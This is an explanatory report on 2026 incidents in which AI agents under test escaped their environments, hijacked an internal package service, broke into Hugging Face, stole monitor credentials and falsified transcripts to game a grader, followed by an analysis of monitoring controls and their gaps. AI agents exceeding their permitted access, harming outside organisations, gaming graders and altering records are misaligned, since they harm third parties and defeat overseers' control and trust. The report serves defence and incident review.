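### The incidents and their dates

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August covers four connected incidents. Most involve ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

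- In May, agents in training used an internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet without permission.
- In late June, agents under test took control of that service, which supplied their machines with software packages.
- In July, agents got out of their test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.
- Also in July, agents took control of the package service again after OpenAI had rebuilt it, and spread from there into other parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

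Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds three cases in which a Claude model under test gained access to a real organisation's systems.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Unnoticed for | Made public | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents in training | 12 May | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 2 weeks | 5 August | 10 weeks |
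| First takeover of the package service | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full, by OpenAI | 1 to 9 days | By 26 August | Up to 2 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | Up to 2½ days | 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| The same break-in | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | 21 July | 1 day |
| Second takeover and its spread | 13 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | 6 days | By 5 August | Up to 2½ weeks |
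| Anthropic's three breaches | April (earliest) | 24 July, by Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks (earliest) | 30 July | 6 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later report, in which the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face must therefore have noticed the intrusion by then.

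OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the talk covered the messages in training and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in only a day after linking it to its own agents. But it had failed to notice the break-in for nine days, and its agents had first reached the internet from the rebuilt service three days before it began. Anthropic also published within a week of finding its incidents, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

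### The signals

Hugging Face was the fastest to notice, through its own monitoring. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security telemetry, and a correlation between several signals exposed the break-in. This supports anomaly detection, although anomalies are easier to detect on a production cluster with a settled routine than on a developer's laptop. The attack happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this one may have taken longer.

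OpenAI found out indirectly. After reading Hugging Face's announcement, it got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, its security monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls inside its research systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, but while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, which had already been revoked, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

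Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Four days earlier, it had written that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Its logs showed in great detail what the agents had done, but no one could tell who operated the agents without comparing those logs with OpenAI's.

In response to OpenAI's first notice, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), Anthropic decided to search its old test transcripts for similar incidents. It started on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs, and the breaches had happened in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms, compared with six runs that contained real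 breaches.

When Anthropic published, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, whose own security system removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic did not learn from the removal that its model had uploaded the package.

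### Alerts that did not stop the agents

The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair, because an OpenAI team had observed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run using the package service for messages and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

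The agents continued until their activity knocked out the package service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and revoked the agents' shared credential. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI had fixed the flaws that the agents used, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or understand what it meant. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response.

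Even the alert that finally led to the discovery took hours to have any effect.

| UTC, 19 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
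| 17:34 | An agent solves the challenge that the test had set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

Most of the serious escalation took place in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in California, which may explain part of the delay. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. The stolen sensor credentials are also a concern, because agents that hold a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it. Companies should keep such credentials where the monitored machines can't reach them.

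Machine speed explains less of this than one might expect. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages under three a minute across all the agents, although noze notes that most of the activity took place in a single day. A fast alert couldn't have prevented every step, but a person who responded within an hour could have stopped most of the attack.

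### How well the logs allowed reconstruction

All the operators and victims that investigated found plenty of records. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events and used language models to analyse it in hours, when it would normally have expected to take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. A company that plans to analyse an agent's activity with a second model should probably check beforehand that the model will accept such material.

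OpenAI had preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline, and it also had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. It invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

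Reading this data was much harder than storing it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also report that a small fraction of the relevant activity is missing from their data.

The agents had tried to falsify the transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had solved their tasks. In places, about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined show a different command from the one the agent ran. The cases found were small and easy to recognise as tests. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not see the agents alter the stored originals, and OpenAI reports no effect on the logs that its graders and monitors use.

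Some transcripts were false even though nobody had edited them, which is a good reason to check transcripts against an endpoint sensor's record of the same commands.

The agents' motives remain somewhat unclear, even though their reasoning is in plain text. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. METR's account seems better supported, because the investigators classified the reasons agents gave for joining the attack. The difference matters little to Hugging Face, though, and establishing it took a special investigation, so a company that monitors agents can't expect to know with confidence why an agent acted each time it gets an alert.

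### Did encryption hide anything?

None of the companies blames encryption for its delay. OpenAI and Anthropic run the models, so they could read the agents' prompts, replies and tool calls without intercepting anything. The agents had sent each other roughly 13,000 messages and files a day on a server that OpenAI operated. Anthropic's evidence was in transcripts for up to three months before anyone looked for it, and finding it then took about a day.

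Encryption played a small part at Hugging Face. Agents encrypted some of the data they copied before moving it, so an interception proxy would not have made those files readable. They also sent much of their traffic through ordinary public web services, including Hugging Face's own, so a list of suspicious addresses would have helped little, even if someone had decrypted the connections.

In these incidents, the records existed, but either nobody read them or nobody acted on them. This conclusion doesn't apply to an employer whose developers use another company's agent, because encryption could well hide the most useful evidence unless the employer collects the session logs.

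### Which control would have noticed sooner?

A record of outgoing connections would have revealed Anthropic's incidents at once. The test machines were not supposed to have internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Any connection to an outside address was therefore a violation, and could have been identified without decrypting it or knowing what normal traffic looked like. One of the models scanned roughly 9,000 targets, which even a crude network monitor should flag. Anthropic agrees that checking the access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

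The same control would have been harder to apply at OpenAI. The package service had legitimate reasons to contact outside servers, so the control would have needed a list of permitted destinations. The first outside site that agents reached through the rebuilt service was a public bug tracker, which would not belong on a list of package registries. An alert on that connection would have come more than three days before confidential data was first obtained from Hugging Face's systems. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July were an even earlier sign. OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July.

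Endpoint and infrastructure monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, says its rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since most of the stages would be familiar from attacks by people. But it is easy to match rules to an attack after the event, and it matters more how often the same rules fire on harmless work. King and colleagues found that one common set of default rules flagged every agent session they tested.

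Identity checks helped less because the agents used working credentials. An agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset after users had accidentally exposed them online. Short-lived tokens would probably have expired before anyone found them. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one credential for the package service, which must have made it harder to tell agents apart.

OpenAI argues for reading the agents' reasoning. It says the monitor it has since introduced to do this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its own tool on an incident it already knows about. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

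### Limits of the public record

All of these incidents happened while laboratories were training or testing agents. The tests ran without safeguards that released products have, and some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, which encouraged agents to look for other routes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's attempts, and these unsolved tasks make up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An ordinary coding agent with a solvable task is less likely to behave this way. However, few companies keep records as complete as these laboratories do.

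Most of the dates also come from the operators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to a few days in July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the agreed scope, so no independent party has confirmed what OpenAI noticed or when. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says any important redactions are disclosed in the report. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a similar review with METR.

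The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs would still leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. The table has the same gap, since an incident that began in June and comes to light next year can't appear there yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than the published cases suggest.

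## Can a gateway or the agent's own software close the gap?

A company can read an agent's model calls without intercepting them by having the agent send them to an AI gateway. An administrator replaces the model provider's address in the agent's settings with the gateway's. Each call is then addressed to the gateway, which decrypts it, checks it against company policy, logs it and forwards it to the provider.

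### One model call through a gateway

In the 90-second run, the reply to the tenth model call asks for the upload to the unfamiliar host. With a gateway, that call would go like this:

1. The agent program opens a TLS connection to the gateway, which presents a genuine certificate in its own name.
2. The agent program logs in with a credential that the company issued for this developer and agent.
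3. The gateway decrypts the request, which contains the conversation so far, and checks it. It might refuse a model that the company hasn't approved, for example, or remove customer records.
4. The gateway adds the company's API key and forwards the request to the provider over another TLS connection.
5. The provider's reply contains a shell command that would send a project file to the unfamiliar host. The gateway logs the reply and compares the command with the company's rules.
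6. If the rules forbid the command, the gateway withholds it, so the agent program never receives it and has nothing to run.

Withholding a command works only if the gateway waits for the whole command. Providers stream their replies, so a gateway that passes on each piece immediately may deliver the command before it has finished checking. Waiting for the complete tool call would slow the agent slightly.

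| | Interception proxy | AI gateway |
|---|---|---|
| How traffic reaches it | The company's network settings | The agent's own settings |
| Certificate | A substitute in the real server's name | A genuine one in the gateway's name |
| Whose traffic it reads | Any program that accepts the substitute | Agents configured to use it |
| Identity in its log | The laptop, often the user | The user, and the agent if it has its own credential |
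| Typical failure | A program rejects the certificate | An agent connects somewhere else |

Certificate pinning and separate lists of trusted roots cause much less trouble for a gateway than for an interception proxy, because a gateway doesn't impersonate another server. But like a proxy, it risks gathering sensitive data in one place, and an outage would stop every agent that depends on it.

### Gateways for tool calls

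Companies can also put a gateway, sometimes called a broker, in front of their MCP servers. Speakeasy, which sells one, explains that the agent connects to the gateway as if it were an ordinary MCP server, while the gateway holds the connections to the real servers. The company gets one log of calls that would otherwise be spread over many servers. Traefik, another vendor, distinguishes a gateway from a plain proxy, which forwards traffic without inspecting each call or applying policy to it.

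A gateway can also limit which tools it offers an agent. Red Hat describes filtering tools by the agent's identity and requiring approval for sensitive calls. OpenZiti's *AI SecOps* describes a gateway that leaves forbidden tools off the list the agent sees, so the agent can't call them.

An MCP gateway would record nothing from the 90-second run, because the developer's agent uses a shell, its own file tools and a version-control program, none of which involves MCP. It is better suited to an agent that works mainly through business systems, such as one that looks up orders and answers customers.

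### What a gateway misses

A gateway would record all 24 tool calls and the results that the agent program sent back, as would an interception proxy that decrypts the model calls. Neither would record anything else that the commands did on the laptop.

The upload also goes directly from the laptop to the unfamiliar host, so the gateway can record the command that triggered it but not the transfer. The gateway has no copy of the file unless the agent read it earlier and so included it in the conversation.

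The gateway logs nothing from an agent that isn't configured to use it. A developer might start an unlisted agent with a personal account, or an approved agent might go back to connecting directly to its provider after someone resets its settings. OpenZiti also notes that a gateway handles the requests sent through it but doesn't control what else an agent can reach. That is correct, though NetFoundry, the company behind OpenZiti, sells a network product for this problem.

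### Blocking the other routes

An agent can bypass a gateway if it has another way to send traffic out. To prevent this, the company has to block the other routes, usually at a firewall or in the settings of the container where the agent runs.

| Outbound rule | Direct call to a known provider | Call through an unlisted relay | Upload to the unfamiliar host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
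| Only the gateway may contact known model providers | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent's container may contact only the gateway, the package registry and the code host | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Restricting only the known model providers is easy and probably catches most honest mistakes, because an agent with the wrong settings stops working. Keeping the provider's API key at the gateway also helps, since an agent that bypasses the gateway then has no company key to use, but neither measure prevents the upload.

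Restricting the agent to a few destinations, a form of microsegmentation, is much stronger because it also covers any process the agent starts. This restriction is hard to impose on a whole laptop because the developer's browser needs access to most of the internet. Companies that want it have reason to move agents into containers or separate virtual machines.

Snowflake, which runs a data platform and sells an AI gateway, cites Meta's rule of thumb that the riskiest agents combine untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The coding agent in the example has all of these. It can hardly work without the project's files or downloaded libraries, so external communication is the easiest to limit.

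### Hooks that run before a tool call

Some agent programs let a company check an action on the laptop itself. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how Claude Code does this with hooks, which are commands, web services or other handlers that it runs automatically at certain points in a session. Before each ordinary tool call, Claude Code can give a hook the session identifier and the tool's name and input, including the full text of a shell command.

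The hook's outcome decides what happens next:

| Outcome | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The hook denies the call | Blocks it and gives the model the reason |
| The hook finishes normally without a decision | Applies the usual permission rules |
| The hook crashes or returns invalid output | By default, lets the call continue as if the hook had made no decision |

A hook could block the two-second upload by detecting that the host isn't on the company's list and denying the call before the shell starts. The model might then try another approach, so the hook has to check every later call too.

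By default, a broken hook gives no protection, and the developer might easily ignore the error notice. A company can instead set a hook to block the action when the hook fails. That makes sense for uploads, although a faulty hook would then interrupt everyone's work.

Administrators can install hooks that users can't switch off in their own settings, and can block all other hooks. The hooks also run inside subagents and receive the subagent's identifier, which solves part of the attribution problem.

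A hook that checks the text of commands can miss what a command does when it runs. Anthropic's example hook blocks shell commands that contain the text for deleting a folder and its contents. If the agent runs a test script that deletes the folder, the command contains only the script's name, so the hook wouldn't block it. A home-made agent may not support hooks.

### OpenTelemetry and the agent's own records

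Agent programs can also export a record of what they do. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, already common in ordinary software. It represents each operation as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and other details. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for starting an agent ("invoke_agent") and running a tool ("execute_tool"), with fields for the agent, the conversation and the model. An agent program that followed these conventions could record the 90-second run as one agent span, 12 model spans and 24 tool spans.

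The conventions aren't final. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. A detection rule that searched for the old name would stop matching without raising an error. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August.

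Claude Code can export its records through OpenTelemetry, though it uses its own event names, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Export is off by default. Even when enabled, it leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls unless they are turned on too, so the record shows that the agent used a shell but not which command it ran. The test run and the upload would again look much the same. To tell them apart, a company has to turn on the details and accept less privacy.

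Administrators can fix the address to which Claude Code sends these records. They also have to lock the setting that turns on each type of record, or a developer can still turn that type off. The company then gets a copy outside the laptop, and each event includes a sequence number that can help a reviewer notice missing events.

By default, Claude Code sends events every five seconds. At the example's pace, the agent makes about two more calls in that time, and the upload could finish before its record leaves the laptop. The export is therefore better for investigating an action than for stopping it.

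It also outlasts the session files on the laptop, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, by which time a company relying on those files would have lost the evidence of a similar incident.

### Can the company trust the agent's log?

An agent program's own records are only as reliable as the program. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself records each model request and tool call and sends the records to a collector run by the company using it. If a faulty or altered copy of Claude Code fails to record a call, the company won't have a record of it in the collector either.

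The objection is weaker for a managed product than it may appear. The model supplies text, but ordinary program code writes the log, so a misled model can't skip an entry without first using a tool to change the program or its settings. Even then, the entries already sent would remain on the company's server. The objection is stronger for a session file that the agent can edit, and strongest for a home-made agent whose author decides what to log. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that agents sometimes try to change the record.

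A company can check the agent's log against kernel records, which the agent program doesn't write. A logged command with no matching process, or a process with no logged command behind it, needs an explanation. But many mismatches are harmless. If Sysdig's estimate of seven processes per logged action held for the 90-second run, more than 140 of the roughly 170 processes would have no log entry of their own. The monitor has to trace each of these back to the command that started it, or it will raise alerts constantly.

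The comparison can reveal a false log but not a harmful action that the agent program logged correctly. In the example, both records would show the same upload to the same host.

### Detectors that judge the whole trajectory

Some detectors evaluate an agent's whole trajectory instead of each action separately. Copying a file and contacting a new host may each be harmless, but together they look suspicious if the developer asked only for a passing test.

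Snowflake built such a detector for its own agents. It puts events from different sources into a common form, splits long sessions into overlapping parts, and removes sensitive data before passing the parts to a model. If the model returns an error or malformed output, the system shows a failure instead of counting the session as harmless.

Snowflake then reviewed 610 internal sessions the detector had flagged, comparing the original requests with what the agents did and what they were authorised to do.

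| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, the share would rise only to 8 percent. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing the company's defences. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace knowing what the person was allowed to do.

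Snowflake says these figures don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The figures also don't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed. But they come from real work, so they are more informative about false alarms than most laboratory tests.

### What the figures mean for automatic blocking

Suppose a company had automatically stopped all 610 sessions. Leaving out the unresolved ones, it would have interrupted 561 legitimate sessions to stop 21 harmful ones. If H is the average harm prevented by stopping a harmful session and I is the average cost of interrupting a legitimate one, blocking is worthwhile only if

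21H > 561I,

or H > 26.7I. A leak of customer data could easily cost 27 times as much as an interrupted session. But the 21 confirmed cases include attempts that something had already blocked, and stopping those sessions would have prevented less harm. The detector also needs several steps of a trajectory before it can judge them, and by then the harmful one may be over.

A sensible approach is to use narrow rules, such as a list of permitted hosts, for automatic blocking and to send the trajectory detector's findings to a reviewer. Snowflake likewise treats a finding as the starting point for an investigation and keeps its other restrictions in place.

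In a rewritten version of the same announcement, Snowflake omits the 610 sessions and describes a two-stage design. A cheap model screens every trajectory, and a more capable one assesses whatever it flags, using information about people's roles and permissions. Snowflake tried this version on two groups:

- The detector initially flagged activity by every user in a group of security testers, with about 6,000 sessions between them. After taking their authorisation into account, it raised no alerts.
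- Among about 12,000 trajectories from other engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real, in which an agent had ended a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were ordinary development that looked like network scanning.

One correct finding out of three is much better than 3.4 percent, but three cases are too few to establish a rate, and Snowflake counted people here instead of sessions. The result for the testers shows that context can remove false alarms, but not whether the detector would notice a tester who misused their authorisation.

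Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 trajectories a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them. That is fewer than about 36 a day, which a small security team could plausibly review.

### Monitoring by the model provider

The model provider receives every prompt and produces every reply, so it can monitor an agent even if the agent's employer has no gateway. Its view resembles a gateway's, and it also misses anything that happens on the laptop and isn't reported back to the model. A provider also sees similar activity across many customers, which may help it recognise a new kind of misuse. But it usually lacks the context that Snowflake found important, such as whether an employee has permission to test a system.

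The employer and the provider may also have different concerns. A provider may look for attacks or weapons work that breaks its terms, but have no reason to object when an agent sends a company's file to an unfamiliar host.

OpenAI has introduced Private Safety Processing, a design that allows automated reviews without OpenAI keeping the customer's content. According to Snowflake, the customer controls the stored content, no outside person reads it, and the customer investigates alerts and chooses what to share. Snowflake helped design the system and plans to feed the system's signals into its own detector, so this is a partner's account.

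This arrangement would give employers useful evidence that they don't normally get. However, the reviews happen separately from the live calls, so they wouldn't stop a two-second upload. They also depend on the customer to follow up.

### Products announced in 2026

Several security companies now combine these methods. Their announcements describe quite different designs:

| Product | Main source of evidence | How it intervenes |
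|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne Singularity ADR | Agent records joined with endpoint events | Blocks actions before they run and can stop a single agent |
| Sysdig AI Defense | Kernel records joined with records from inside the agent program | Allows, holds or blocks an action, and ends the process if one gets through |
| Zscaler AI Broker and Endpoint AI Security | Brokers for MCP and agent-to-agent traffic, plus a separate endpoint product | Limits which agents can reach which resources and blocks threats on the device |

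SentinelOne's product is designed to connect a process to its cause. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*, it shows the user's request, the AI assistant, the MCP server and the resulting process in one chain. SentinelOne says the product can also flag differences between what a user asked for and what the agent did. Snowflake's review suggests that flagging these differences is the hardest part to do without many false alarms.

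Sysdig's product considers what an agent's credentials give access to. In its example, reading a credential for a test environment is noise, while reading the key that administers the production systems is an incident. This should reduce false alarms. Help Net Security also reports that the product builds on Falco, the rule engine whose default rules flagged every session in the test by King and colleagues. Sysdig may well use better rules for agents, so a buyer should ask about them.

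Zscaler's broker is closest to a gateway. Techzine reports that it includes a registry of agents and the resources they can access. The broker alone wouldn't handle the upload in the 90-second run, because a shell command uses neither MCP nor an agent-to-agent protocol. Zscaler's endpoint product, which covers browsers, extensions and local AI tools, might detect the upload.

These descriptions all come from the vendors, and none of the three announcements includes detection or false-alarm rates. The designs are reasonable, but a company can't tell from the announcements which product works best. It would have to run each one on its own developers' ordinary work, without blocking anything at first, and count the alerts.

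### Logs written for AI readers

A language model may end up reading whatever records a company collects, and an attacker may have planted instructions in them. He and Yu's August 2026 proposal, agent-native telemetry, addresses this problem for records that AI agents read when they diagnose faults in cloud systems. He and Yu expressly distinguish these from records of what agents themselves do, so their results apply only indirectly to agent monitoring.

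Their format stores changes of state, such as a service going from "ready" to "degraded", as short typed values. Free text, such as an error message, goes into separate storage, and the record contains only a reference to it. He and Yu introduced 120 faults into two test applications and asked models to find the causes. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | OpenTelemetry records in JSON | Proposed format with its query service |
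|---|---|---|
| Size of a record | 512 bytes | 18 bytes |
| Tokens read per fault | 34,180 | 3,820 |
| Mean time to find the cause | 184 seconds | 46 seconds |
| F1 score | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| Planted instructions that misled the model | 31 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The 96 percent saving in size is measured against JSON, an unusually wordy format. Against the best specialised log compressor in the same comparison, which needs 31 bytes per record, the saving is about 41 percent. Zero successes in 50 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. The models date from 2024, and current ones might do better with ordinary logs.

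The format also depends on the software to record events accurately and keep its signing key safe. Someone who controls the machine running that software could sign false records, so a signed agent log still needs to be compared with an independent one.

In 48 of the 50 attacks, the model never opened the free text that contained the planted instruction. Skipping such text works well for diagnosing a faulty service, where the state changes usually reveal the cause. When a coding agent unexpectedly uploads a file, however, the planted text may be the best evidence of why, and a monitoring model that avoided such text would miss it.
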